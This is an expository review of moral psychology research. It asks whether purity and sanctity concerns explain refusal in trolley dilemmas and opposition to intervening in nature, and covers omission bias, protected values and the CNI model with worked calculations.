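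None of these studies measured sanctity scores and support for intervention in the same people. Sleegers and colleagues mention that people may see nature as sacred but didn't measure whether they do, and Billet and colleagues didn't ask about relieving natural suffering. The closest evidence is the link between sanctity scores and opposition in the five-country survey on gene editing, which didn't ask about wild animals. Sanctity is therefore a plausible explanation for resistance to changing wild nature, but it has no direct support.

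The usual purity scale would be a poor way to test whether reverence for nature plays a part in opposition to altering wild animals, because so much of the scale is about sex and God. Researchers could instead use the ecospirituality scale and also ask how likely people think an intervention is to go wrong. If ecospiritual people opposed altering wild animals' genes even when they expected no side effects, that would be good evidence that reverence for nature plays a part.

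A further difficulty is that removing predators harms some animals to protect others. Psychologists have posed a similar dilemma in which opening a dam would save many species of fish but wipe out a few. Someone who does not think nature is sacred might still refuse in both cases because they consider killing worse than letting die.

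## Trolley dilemmas: who refuses to sacrifice one person to save several?

In several studies, people's purity scores helped predict whether they would kill one person to save several others in a trolley dilemma. In most of these studies, people with high scores were more likely to refuse. We wouldn't expect this if sanctity is a concern with bodies, souls and sacred things, because trolley dilemmas involve nothing impure, such as incest, eating a pet or editing a gene.

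*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. In the average country, 81 percent would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker, but only 51 percent would push a large man off the footbridge. An intermediate version, in which the worker's body stops the diverted trolley, got 72 percent. The order was the same in all 42 countries, so the details of the case affect people in much the same way everywhere. But those details can't explain why people who read the same story disagree, and they split almost evenly over the footbridge. The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so these figures may overstate how many people would accept the sacrifice.

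### Care and purity as predictors

In 2015, Damien Crone and Simon Laham compared the moral foundation scores of 307 people with their answers to sacrificial dilemmas. People with higher care or purity scores were less willing to endorse killing one person to save several, while people with higher loyalty scores were more willing. Care and purity explained similar amounts of unique variance in their answers.

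Researchers measure unique variance because foundation scores overlap. Someone who scores high on purity tends to score high on loyalty and authority too, so researchers can't tell from a simple correlation which score matters. To find the unique variance of a score, they first predict people's answers from all five scores, then leave that score out and see how much worse the prediction gets. Suppose all five scores account for 20 percent of the variation in answers, and the four without purity account for 15 percent. The unique variance of purity is then 5 percent. Variation that care and purity both account for is not included in the unique variance of either.

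Crone and Laham meant their study to test dyadic morality, the theory that perceived harm alone drives moral judgment. Pushing a stranger off a bridge fits the theory's template of harm almost perfectly, so care should be by far the best predictor of people's answers, but purity predicted them about as well. Moral Foundations Theory can accommodate this result more easily because it allows several concerns to influence one judgment.

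A defender of dyadic morality could reasonably reply, though, that a trolley dilemma has victims on both sides, since five people die if nobody acts. Compassionate people therefore have a reason to refuse the sacrifice and a reason to accept it, and the two may largely cancel out. Care would then be a weak predictor even if everyone were thinking only about harm. The care score also measures how much compassion matters to a person in general, while the theory is about how much harm the person sees in this act. These objections weaken the test, but they don't explain why purity scores are related to people's answers at all.

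### Judging the act or its impact

Hannikainen, Miller and Cushman offer an explanation in *Act versus Impact*, which distinguishes between judging an action, such as punching someone, and judging its outcome, such as a bruise. People who concentrate on the action may imagine performing it themselves, and condemn it in others if the thought repels them. Someone who judges this way might condemn both pushing a stranger and eating a dead pet, because both are unpleasant to imagine doing, even though only the push hurts anybody.

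To measure these two tendencies, the researchers wrote 18 statements and gave them to 612 visitors to the Moral Sense Test, a website run by Harvard's psychology department. Nine measure action focus, including "Certain ways of behaving are wrong no matter what the situation" and "By and large, morality is about doing what feels right." The other nine measure outcome focus, for example "The point of morality is to end suffering and promote happiness." People who agreed with one set also tended to agree with the other (correlation 0.47), so the two aren't opposites. Social conservatives scored slightly higher than liberals on action focus (0.18) and slightly lower on outcome focus (−0.15).

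In the second study, 407 people judged eight acts such as French-kissing an uncle at a family party or having a tail surgically attached. Condemning these acts correlated with action focus (0.30) but not with outcome focus. People who were easily disgusted also condemned the acts more. This link was stronger among people who said they judge others by imagining what they would have done themselves (0.55) than among those who said they consider who is affected (0.30).

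An effect of question order makes these self-descriptions less convincing. Participants also rated how much they relied on imagining themselves in the other person's place. These ratings correlated with condemnation at 0.32 when people gave them after judging the acts, but at only 0.01 when they gave them first. Some people may have condemned a harmless act and then described their method in a way that fit the verdict.

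The third study compared the two tendencies with the foundation scores of 471 people.

| Foundation | Correlation with action focus | Correlation with outcome focus |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Authority | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Purity | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Purity scores were associated only with a focus on actions, while care scores were associated with a focus on both actions and outcomes. This is the pattern a defender of dyadic morality needs. If people with high care scores dislike the act of killing but also want the best outcome, those two motives will conflict in a trolley dilemma. People with high purity scores dislike the act but have no particular tendency to focus on the outcome.

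However, the correlation of 0.45 may be partly due to similar wording. One action-focus statement is that if an act would be repugnant for me to do, it is probably wrong for someone else to do. This resembles the purity item on disgusting but harmless acts, so people who agree with both may be giving the same opinion twice.

### How strong is the link?

Only the fourth study included sacrificial dilemmas. The 123 participants who passed the attention checks rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the sacrifice was in three cases. One was a trolley case. In the standard versions of the other two, someone smothers a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group of hiding villagers, and someone throws an injured passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Condemning the sacrifice correlated with purity at 0.43, care at 0.36, authority at 0.34 and loyalty at 0.29.

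Squaring these correlations shows that purity accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in verdicts and care for about 13 percent, which leaves most of it unexplained. Hannikainen and colleagues write that purity "appeared to be the stronger of the two", but their sample of 123 people was too small to show this. The correlation of 0.43 for purity is compatible with a true value from about 0.27 to 0.56, and the correlation of 0.36 for care with a true value from about 0.20 to 0.50.

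A direct comparison also depends on how closely care and purity scores are correlated. If the correlation is 0.18, as it was in another American sample, the true difference could be anything from 0.13 in favor of care to 0.27 in favor of purity. Even if care and purity were equally good predictors, a study of this size would find a gap of 0.07 or more about half the time. Detecting such a gap reliably would take around 2,000 people. The study provides good evidence that purity is related to condemning the sacrifice, but none that purity matters more than care.

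The fourth study also didn't measure action focus, so it couldn't test whether action focus explains the link between purity and refusal. The earlier results suggest that action focus explains only part of the link. If it explained all of it, the correlation between purity and refusal should equal the correlation between purity and action focus, 0.45, multiplied by the correlation between action focus and refusal. For that product to match the observed 0.43, action focus and refusal would have to correlate at about 0.96, which is hardly possible for a nine-item questionnaire.

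In the second study, action focus correlated at 0.30 with condemning impure acts. If its correlation with condemning sacrifices is about the same, it would produce a correlation of only 0.14 between purity and refusal, roughly a third of what the researchers found. The true figure may be higher if the questionnaire is a poor measure of how strongly people dislike an action. Most of its statements require people to describe how they make moral judgments, which they may not know.

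### Religion and rules

Religious people score higher on purity, and one purity item asks about God's approval. If religion makes people unwilling to break moral rules for a good cause, it could explain why purity scores predict refusal.

Piazza and Sousa (2014), in *Religiosity, political orientation, and consequentialist moral thinking*, asked participants whether acts such as killing, lying, stealing, incest and treason were never permissible, permissible if they would do more good than harm, or obligatory in that case. Religious people and conservatives were more likely to choose "never," even when the researchers took disgust sensitivity into account. They were also more likely to call harmless taboo violations impermissible. Dolan (2013), in *Liberals and conservatives approach moral judgments in fundamentally different ways*, gives the total number of participants as 688 and reports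 one exception, which was that American conservatives were willing to accept torture if it served a greater good.

Piazza told Dolan that a follow-up study with Justin Landy had narrowed the explanation. The religious people who refused to break rules were mostly those who believe that moral truths come from God and that human reason can't discover them. Piazza and Landy wrote a 20-item scale to measure this belief and gave it to 211 Americans, along with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 11 dilemmas in which someone could break a rule to bring about a better outcome. Most of these dilemmas were about everyday matters such as lying, breaking a contract or disobeying a teacher. Only one, on assisted suicide, was about ending a life.

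People with higher sanctity scores tended to be less willing to break the rules (a correlation of −0.38). The published correlations can also be used to calculate how much of this link remains among people who are alike in some other respect.

| Held constant | Correlation of sanctity with willingness to break the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.38 |
| Political conservatism | −0.29 |
| How religious the person is | −0.18 |
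| Belief that morality comes from God | −0.07 |

Among people who believe equally strongly that morality comes from God, sanctity scores are almost unrelated to willingness to break the rules. But stronger belief still predicts less willingness to break the rules among people with the same sanctity score, with a correlation of −0.31. When Piazza and Landy added all five foundation scores to a prediction that already included this belief, they explained only about one percent more of the variation.

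This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it compares sanctity directly with its rivals in the same people. A defender of Moral Foundations Theory could reasonably object that holding belief in God's moral authority constant also removes some of the sanctity. Sanctity scores correlated with that belief at 0.72, and in Shweder's ethic of divinity a sacred order is part of what sanctity means. But this objection makes sanctity mainly a belief about what God commands, and the evolutionary account of disgust and germs does little to explain why such a belief would make people keep a promise.

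The study's findings may not apply to trolley dilemmas, since someone may refuse to lie for a good cause and still divert a trolley. Piazza and Landy think it more likely that religion leads people to follow strict rules than the reverse, but their survey can't show which came first.

### Conservatism, sacred life and harsh judges

Conservatives might refuse the sacrifice for reasons unrelated to purity. Graham, Haidt and Nosek found signs that conservatives dislike moral trade-offs in general, and in the fourth study by Hannikainen and colleagues, social conservatism correlated at 0.28 with condemning the sacrifice. But politics seems to be the weaker predictor. In Piazza and Landy's sample, sanctity was still clearly related to people's answers after controlling for politics, while controlling for sanctity reduced the correlation for conservatism from −0.27 to −0.09. The torture result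 also counts against the idea that conservatives oppose trade-offs in general.

Another possibility is that people with high purity scores regard human life as sacred and therefore believe nobody may trade it. The sanctity foundation would then apply to trolley dilemmas after all. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* (Paruzel-Czachura, Domurat and Nowak, 2023) provides some indirect support. Among 479 women, those who were pro-life scored higher on purity than those who were pro-choice, but they also scored higher on loyalty and authority.

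The results for individual dilemmas in Piazza and Landy's study suggest that the sacredness of life only partly explains religious people's objections. They were most opposed to assisted suicide (a correlation of −0.43 with willingness to help), as expected if they considered life sacred. But they were also more opposed than others to breaking a contract (−0.34) and to lying (−0.33), where no life was at stake. They weren't stricter about every rule, since they were no more opposed than others to damaging a car or breaking in to steal something.

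The belief that life is sacred also doesn't determine whom to save, because the five people on the track have sacred lives too. To refuse because life is sacred, a person must also believe that killing violates a life in a way that letting someone die does not. By contrast, opponents of engineered food can ban it without giving up another part of nature they want to protect.

Finally, people with high purity scores may just be harsh judges. Someone who tends to pick high numbers will rate more moral concerns as relevant and more acts as wrong, so all their scores will rise together. The fourth study by Hannikainen and colleagues fits this explanation, because condemning the sacrifice was associated with all four foundations they report. In the gene-editing survey, too, opponents scored high on care and fairness as well as sanctity.

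Work on disgust gives another reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza found that easily disgusted people make harsher moral judgments, but so do people who are sensitive to many other feelings. Easily disgusted people also give more extreme ratings of things unrelated to morality. A correlation between disgust and moral condemnation may therefore show only that some people react more strongly in general.

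People who care little about morality could also produce the same pattern, because they would rate every foundation low and see little wrong with pushing a stranger. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, several studies have linked accepting the sacrifice to psychopathy and to reduced concern about harming others. A few such people in a sample would be enough to make both care and purity look like reasons for refusing.

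Harshness or indifference alone can't explain the differences between foundations, because every foundation would then be related to people's answers in the same direction. In Crone and Laham's study, higher loyalty scores were associated with accepting the sacrifice. In Piazza and Landy's, care and fairness had almost no relationship with people's answers (−0.09 and 0.02), while sanctity had a moderate one. General harshness probably still inflates some of these correlations, especially where participants rate how wrong something is.

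Disgust may still contribute a little. *Disgust and Deontology*, a study summarized in Science Trends' *Disgust-Sensitive Individuals More Likely To Prefer Order, Hierarchy, And Rule-Based Judgments*, found that people more sensitive to contamination were slightly more likely to endorse rule-based morality. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that disgust was most strongly associated with purity violations and deontological morality, particularly on questions of sex and religion. But the results varied widely between studies, and rules about sex may have little to do with trolley dilemmas.

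### A contrary result from Poland

Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices*, found that people with higher purity scores were more likely to accept the sacrifice, whereas all these explanations assume that such people refuse it. People with higher scores on loyalty and on proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve, were also more likely to accept it. The paper reports three studies with 765 people, which tested a Polish version of the questionnaire that Atari and colleagues had rebuilt in 2023.

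The loyalty result agrees with Crone and Laham's. Hannikainen and colleagues found that loyalty correlated with refusing, but they reported simple correlations, which don't control for purity. People who score high on loyalty also tend to score high on purity, and the two correlated at 0.62 in Piazza and Landy's sample. Loyalty could therefore correlate with refusing overall but with accepting among people who have the same purity score.

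The purity result is harder to explain. The new questionnaire has no item about God's approval, and its most representative purity items concern chastity and virginity. If belief in God's commands is what makes people refuse, a scale that mainly measures sexual attitudes might no longer correlate with refusal. But the more religious Polish participants still scored higher on purity, so the change of items probably isn't enough to reverse the relationship. Culture may also matter, if religious people in Poland have learned different rules about when someone may kill or feel a stronger duty to rescue the five.

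Cantarero and colleagues had more participants than Crone and Laham plus the fourth study by Hannikainen and colleagues, so their result deserves at least as much weight. To find out whether the country or the questionnaire explains the difference, researchers could give people in Poland and the United States the same dilemmas and both versions of the questionnaire. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to treat refusing the sacrifice as a general feature of people who care about sanctity.

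The large survey by Awad and colleagues, which didn't measure purity, found that people accepted more sacrifices in countries where it is easier to form new relationships, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries. This held when the researchers adjusted for religiosity, individualism and national income, though Asian countries accounted for most of the pattern. The researchers suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and that looking untrustworthy does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If this explanation is right, some people refuse partly because of how accepting the sacrifice would make them look to others.

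### Are people who accept the sacrifice utilitarians?

Many of these researchers describe refusal as a rejection of utilitarian thinking. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2015) objects that the dilemmas reveal very little about such thinking, because utilitarianism requires people to do whatever produces the most welfare, counting everyone equally, including strangers and animals. A utilitarian would kill one person to save two, or fifty to save fifty-one. Very few people who accept the usual trade of one life for five would go that far. Most also say only that the sacrifice is permissible, while a utilitarian would say it is required.

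On Kahane's account, people who accept the sacrifice are using ordinary morality. They believe in both a rule against killing and a duty to rescue people in an emergency, and they think five lives are enough to outweigh the rule. People who refuse may believe in the same rule and duty but think it takes more lives to outweigh the rule, and many of them would push the man to save a thousand. This would explain why most participants accept some sacrifices and reject others, which would make little sense if they had given up the rule against killing.

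Kahane and colleagues tested whether people who accept sacrificing one person to save several care more about the general good. They asked participants about giving money to people in poor countries, putting family and compatriots first, and identifying with all of humanity. People who accepted more sacrifices were either no more impartial than others or less so. Kahane and colleagues later developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (*Beyond sacrificial harm*, 2018), which measures willingness to harm one person for the greater good separately from impartial concern for everyone.

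Some dilemmas give people other reasons to accept the sacrifice. In the usual crying-baby and lifeboat cases, the person who kills also saves their own life, and the victim would have died anyway. Either fact could persuade people who aren't utilitarians, though neither matters to those who are. Two of the three dilemmas that Hannikainen and colleagues used are of this kind, so their participants may have disagreed about self-interest or about killing someone who would die anyway as much as about the greater good.

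The best reply to Kahane builds on the point that a single answer is ambiguous, and tries to separate the motives behind it with a method called process dissociation. Participants judge two versions of each dilemma. One might ask about killing someone to save several lives, and the other about killing someone to spare several people a minor injury. People who reject the killing in both versions score high on rejecting harm, while those who accept it only when it saves lives score high on improving outcomes. A person can score high or low on both.

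Bostyn, Roets and Conway, in *Sensitivity to Moral Principles Predicts Both Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, describe earlier research in which people to whom morality was especially important scored high on both tendencies, as did people who found it very distressing to see others suffer. So people who accept a sacrifice may still care about the victim, and the studies on psychopathy apply to only some of them.

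With process dissociation, researchers can still use the dilemmas to study how people weigh harm against benefit, but the method doesn't show that ordinary people are utilitarians. Conway (2024), in *Fair to Kill One to Save Five*, says that the two scores describe patterns of answers, not philosophical commitments, so Kahane's main point stands. For the same reason, even where purity scores predict refusal, they don't show that people who care about sanctity ignore consequences, since these people may consider the five lives and still think they are too few to justify killing one.

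Research by Bostyn and colleagues supports this reading. In five studies with about 1,200 people, they measured how much worse participants thought it was to cause a death than to allow one. Those who saw a larger difference scored higher on rejecting harm, but also on improving outcomes. Thinking that killing is worse than letting die evidently doesn't make people indifferent to how many die. In the usual dilemmas, however, people who object to killing give the same answer as people who would rather not intervene at all, because refusing to kill means doing nothing.

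## Dilemmas that separate refusing to harm from refusing to act

When purity scores predict refusal in trolley dilemmas, we can't tell whether people who care about sanctity object to killing or to acting, because refusing avoids both. The same problem arises in questions about gene editing and wild animals, because people who want nature left as it is also favor doing nothing.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a version of the footbridge dilemma that separates refusing to harm from preferring not to act. The man is about to fall off the bridge, and his fall would stop the trolley and save the five people, but a bystander could grab his arm. Doing nothing saves the most people, while following the norm of protecting a life requires action. Bystanders who put the man's life ahead of the total will therefore grab his arm, and those who simply prefer not to act will let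 him fall.

### Preferring action or preferring a moral code

Damien Crone and Simon Laham, whose earlier study linked purity scores to refusal, tested how much this confound matters by pairing ordinary dilemmas with reversed ones. In the reversed trolley case, someone else is about to divert the trolley, killing one worker to save five, and the participant can step in to stop them. Comparing a participant's two answers helps distinguish a refusal to harm from a refusal to act.

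| Would you divert the trolley? | Would you stop someone else from diverting it? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Wanting to save the most lives |
| No | Yes | Following a rule against killing |
| No | No | Preferring not to act |
| Yes | Yes | Preferring to act |

*Utilitarian preferences or action preferences?* (Crone and Laham, 2017) reports two studies in which people's general tendency to endorse action predicted their answers to sacrificial dilemmas about as well as their preferred moral code did. It concludes that the usual dilemmas are poor indicators of moral preferences. If this is right, a trait that makes people hesitant to act could predict refusal as well as one that makes them principled.

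### Omission bias

Psychologists had long studied the reluctance to act as omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than the same harm allowed by not acting. For example, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in 1990 that many people oppose a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many people as the disease it prevents.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave people pairs of options, an act and an omission with the same intentions, motives and consequences. People often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the harmful act, and those who did so tended to think that omissions don't cause outcomes. The researchers didn't find the reverse effect for good outcomes, so stronger reactions to actions in general don't fully explain the result. A few participants accepted greater harm to avoid acting.

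A meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples. The average difference between acts and omissions, known as omission bias, was 0.45 standard deviations, close to what psychologists call a medium effect. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77, and there was some sign that journals had favored positive results. The bias was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

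People also excuse omissions when they judge sanctity offenses. In a study reported in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated how wrong various offenses were when committed by action and by omission. The averages below leave out anyone who saw nothing wrong with either version.

| Offense | By action | By omission | Omission as a share of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 19.96 | 11.81 | 59% |
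| Flag-burning | 11.60 | 6.90 | 59% |
| Cannibalism | 18.01 | 11.24 | 62% |
| Group sex | 6.99 | 4.44 | 64% |
| Littering | 12.06 | 9.80 | 81% |

People judged cannibalism and group sex less wrong when they involved omission rather than action, and the reduction was about as large as it was for injury. This fits poorly with a strict contamination rule, under which a defilement has still happened even if someone merely allowed it. The result also doesn't suggest that the difference between acting and not acting matters more for sanctity than for harm. But the study compared kinds of offense, so it can't show whether people who care strongly about sanctity are more reluctant to act than others.

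### The dam dilemma

Some people who prefer omissions seem to hold protected values, which they refuse to trade for any benefit. Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed in *Protected Values* that these values express rules about actions rather than about consequences. For instance, a rule against causing extinctions forbids wiping out one species but doesn't require rescuing twenty.

This suggests that people with protected values should show an especially strong omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, tested the prediction with several dilemmas. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them, but the change in water level would wipe out two species downstream. Participants said whether they would open the dam, and then how many downstream species they would be willing to lose, at most, by opening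 it.

Dividing that number by 20 gives a threshold. Someone who cared only about how many species survive would accept losing 19 to save 20, a threshold of 0.95. Someone who would open the dam only if it killed no more than two would have a threshold of 0.1. Some participants wouldn't open it if doing so killed even one species, although leaving it closed meant losing all 20.

Later, participants said whether causing the extinction of fish species was unobjectionable, acceptable for a large enough benefit, or unacceptable no matter how great the benefit. Those who chose the last answer counted as having a protected value, and they tended to have lower thresholds. Ritov and Baron found this link between protected values and omission bias in three experiments.

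Baron and Ritov found it again in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009). They also changed people's apparent emotional responses without changing their protected values or omission bias, and concluded that emotions aren't the only cause. Disgust is therefore unlikely to fully explain why people refuse such trade-offs, though it may still play some part.

### When protected values go with action

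Other researchers doubted that protected values make people passive. People who feel strongly about the environment often campaign, recycle and give money, which suggests that their values oblige them to act. To test this, Tanner and Medin (2004) gave 78 students four environmental problems in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, including contaminated drinking water and genetically engineered crops. Each problem offered a choice between acting and doing nothing. One option had a certain result and the other a risky one, with equal expected results.

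Students with protected values on three or four of the problems chose to act 66 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for students with one or none. They were also more likely to explain a choice by citing a duty to prevent harm or to help, but no more likely to cite a prohibition on causing harm.

The two teams asked different questions, which helps explain why this result looks like the opposite of Ritov and Baron's. In the dam study, people had a protected value if they said that causing an extinction is never acceptable, which is a prohibition. Tanner and Medin counted people who agreed that "people should do this no matter how small the benefits," which is a duty to act. Unsurprisingly, the prohibition went with inaction and the duty with action. Opening the dam also destroys some of what the person wants to protect, while Tanner and Medin deliberately made their choices more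 symmetrical.

Tanner and Medin's result is also modest. The comparison of 66 and 45 percent leaves out the students in the middle, who had exactly two protected values. Across the whole sample, the number of protected values correlated at only 0.24 with the number of times a student chose to act.

Even a refusal in the original type of dilemma may not reflect a rule against causing harm. Tanner and Medin describe unpublished work in which they asked people why they wouldn't give a logging company 100 square miles of forest in a national park to save 1,000 square miles elsewhere. Participants often said that the park might have historical or sentimental value, or that they had an obligation to protect national parks from loggers, but they rarely mentioned a prohibition. People with these reasons refuse the trade because they are committed to a particular place, and they might do a great deal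 to defend it.

Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, asked instead whether people with protected values ignore quantities. They gave 74 students the dam dilemma, a similar one about the forest, and one about sending a food convoy to a larger refugee camp. Half the students named a threshold, as in Ritov and Baron's study. The others said yes or no to a series of trade-offs, such as opening the dam if it would kill 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species.

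Students with more protected values accepted less harm in the group that named a threshold (a correlation of −0.57) but more harm in the group that answered the series of questions (0.38). Although each group had only 37 students, the difference between the correlations is far too large to be due to chance.

Bartels and Medin suggest that the request for a threshold draws people's attention to whether to cause any harm at all, while the series of questions makes it seem that some trade-off is appropriate. They compare this to selling a family heirloom. The owner may be reluctant to sell at any price but, after deciding to sell, may insist on the best price possible because the heirloom matters so much.

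Their measure has a weakness, which they acknowledge in a footnote. A student who said yes even to losing 18 species got the highest score for sensitivity to quantity. But that student may have wanted to open the dam whatever the numbers, just as one who always said no may have wanted to leave it alone. The study shows that people with protected values don't always choose inaction, but it doesn't establish that they weigh the numbers more carefully than others.

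In a later experiment in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008), 48 students rated their approval of government officials' decisions from 1 to 8. One official opens the dam, knowing that this will kill 16 species of fish but save 20. Another refuses to kill any fish, and all 20 species die.

When students saw only one of the two decisions, those with a protected value for what the harmful action destroyed approved of that action less than other students did (4.30 compared with 5.39). Protected values made almost no difference to approval of inaction (4.07 compared with 4.17). So students with a protected value rated acting and not acting about equally, with no preference for inaction, while other students rated acting higher because it had the better outcome.

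About two months later, 32 of the same students judged both decisions side by side. This time they clearly preferred the official who acted, whether or not they had a protected value. If people set aside absolute rules this easily outside the laboratory, those rules would hinder compromise much less than survey answers suggest.

### One dilemma in four versions

These experiments vary the benefits of an action, or offer a choice between acting and not acting, but they don't measure each influence separately in the same person. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model to measure three influences separately. C stands for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to moral norms, and I for a general preference for inaction. The model uses dilemmas based on real events, such as the 2014 debate over whether to bring home Kent Brantly, an American doctor who had caught Ebola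 in Liberia.

In the dilemma inspired by that case, the participant plays the director of a hospital in a developing country. A foreign student volunteering there has caught a rare and highly contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give her a drug that stops the virus from spreading. The virus wouldn't kill her, but the drug will, because she has an immune deficiency. In the other two versions, the virus will kill her unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which could spread the virus. The danger to other people also varies by version. The virus either is deadly to children and the elderly or causes only severe stomach cramps.

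| Possible action | Effect of the virus on others | Consequences favor | The norm favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her the drug | Deadly | Acting | Not acting |
| Give her the drug | Cramps | Not acting | Not acting |
| Send her home | Cramps | Acting | Acting |
| Send her home | Deadly | Not acting | Acting |

Giving the patient the drug to stop a deadly virus has the structure of a trolley dilemma, since it kills her to save several others. A dislike of acting shows most clearly in the case where sending her home would save her life and others risk only cramps. Both the consequences and the norm of saving a life favor action there, so someone who still does nothing can't be following either.

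### Deriving the equations

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. The answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. An I above 0.5 means a general preference for inaction, and an I below 0.5 means a general preference for action.

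The probability of inaction in any version is the sum of the probabilities of the routes that lead to it. When the director could use the drug against a deadly virus, consequences favor acting, so the consequences route adds nothing. The norm favors inaction, which adds (1 − C)N, and the general preference for inaction adds (1 − C)(1 − N)I. The probability of refusing the sacrifice is therefore (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I.

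When the director could send the student home and others risk only cramps, both the consequences and the norm favor action. Only the general preference for inaction can then produce inaction, so the probability of inaction is (1 − C)(1 − N)I. In the two versions where consequences favor inaction, we add C to this probability.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both have a C of 0.25. Ana has an N of 0.60 and an I of 0.90, so she follows norms fairly often and otherwise nearly always does nothing. Ben has an N of 0.92 and an I of 0.50, so he nearly always follows norms when consequences don't decide his response, and he has no general preference for inaction.

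| Version | Probability of not acting | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, deadly virus | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 72% | 72% |
| Drug, cramps | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 97% | 97% |
| Send home, cramps | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 27% | 3% |
| Send home, deadly virus | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 52% | 28% |

For Ana, the probability of refusing the sacrifice is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72. For Ben, it is 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.69 + 0.03 = 0.72. But when sending the student home would save her life at little risk to anyone else, Ana leaves her to die 27 percent of the time and Ben only 3 percent. A researcher who used only trolley dilemmas would miss this difference and think they had the same moral outlook.

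Process dissociation wouldn't separate Ana and Ben either, because it uses only pairs like the two versions with the drug, and Ana gives the same answer as Ben to each.

Researchers work in the other direction, calculating the parameters from the answers. Ana's two answers about the drug differ by 0.97 − 0.72 = 0.25, which is C. Her answers about the drug with a deadly virus and about sending the student home with cramps differ by 0.72 − 0.27 = 0.45. This difference equals (1 − C)N, so N is 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. The remaining parameter, I, is 0.27 ÷ (0.75 × 0.40) = 0.90.

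There are four equations but only three unknowns, so the model can be checked. The two answers about sending the student home should also differ by C. Real answers never fit perfectly, so researchers choose the parameter values that fit best overall and test whether the remaining mismatch is too large. According to Gawronski and Ng, the model has fit adequately in all but a few studies.

### What the model has revealed

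Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. One of their clearest findings is that the wording of the question matters. People prefer inaction more strongly when asked whether they would do something than when asked whether doing it is acceptable. The correlation between the type of question and I, the measure of this preference, was 0.215. People are also less sensitive to norms when asked what they would do (a correlation of −0.150). In a trolley dilemma, a stronger preference for inaction makes people refuse more often, while a weaker sensitivity to norms makes them refuse less often. The two effects can therefore cancel out, so that the type of question appears not to matter.

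This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis of omission bias, in which people distinguished acts from omissions more sharply when judging than when deciding what to do. The preference for inaction may therefore reflect more than omission bias. People deciding what to do might also fear making a mistake or being blamed, which they needn't worry about when judging a stranger.

The preference for inaction is also much harder to measure than the other two parameters. When American participants repeated the test after a month, their scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I. This is partly because a person's answers to different dilemmas give inconsistent estimates of I even within one session. The preference may be more a reaction to particular stories than a lasting trait.

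In a Polish study of 702 people, the three parameters helped explain why more people divert the trolley than push the man. Sensitivity to consequences predicted answers more strongly in the switch dilemma, and sensitivity to norms predicted them more strongly in the footbridge dilemma. A preference for inaction significantly predicted refusal only in the footbridge dilemma. If purity works through a reluctance to act, it should therefore predict refusal to push the man better than refusal to pull the switch. However, the inaction parameter (I) had low reliability, which could have hidden a link with refusal in the switch dilemma.

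The model also changes how some familiar findings are interpreted. People with more psychopathic traits accept more sacrifices in trolley dilemmas. In the CNI studies, they were much less sensitive to norms (−0.454) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.147), so they don't appear to care more about saving the most people. People who were more willing in principle to harm one person for the greater good were also less sensitive to norms (−0.442) and no more sensitive to consequences. This supports Kahane's claim that accepting a sacrifice reveals little about concern for the general good.

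In three studies, liberals were slightly more sensitive to consequences than conservatives (correlations of 0.12 to 0.13), but the two groups didn't differ in sensitivity to norms or in preference for inaction. Conservatives score higher on purity, so if purity predicted refusal only because it reflects conservatism, we would expect people who score higher on purity to be less sensitive to consequences rather than more inclined toward inaction. But the political difference in sensitivity to consequences is too small to account for much of the link between purity and refusal.

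### Is inaction separate from morality?

In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) object that the model treats a preference for inaction as an alternative to deontological judgment. Deontological rules mostly forbid actions, and "first, do no harm" leads to inaction whenever every available action would hurt someone. A person who consistently follows that rule will have a high I even though they are acting on a moral principle. Baron and Goodwin argue that a preference for inaction explains why people give deontological answers.

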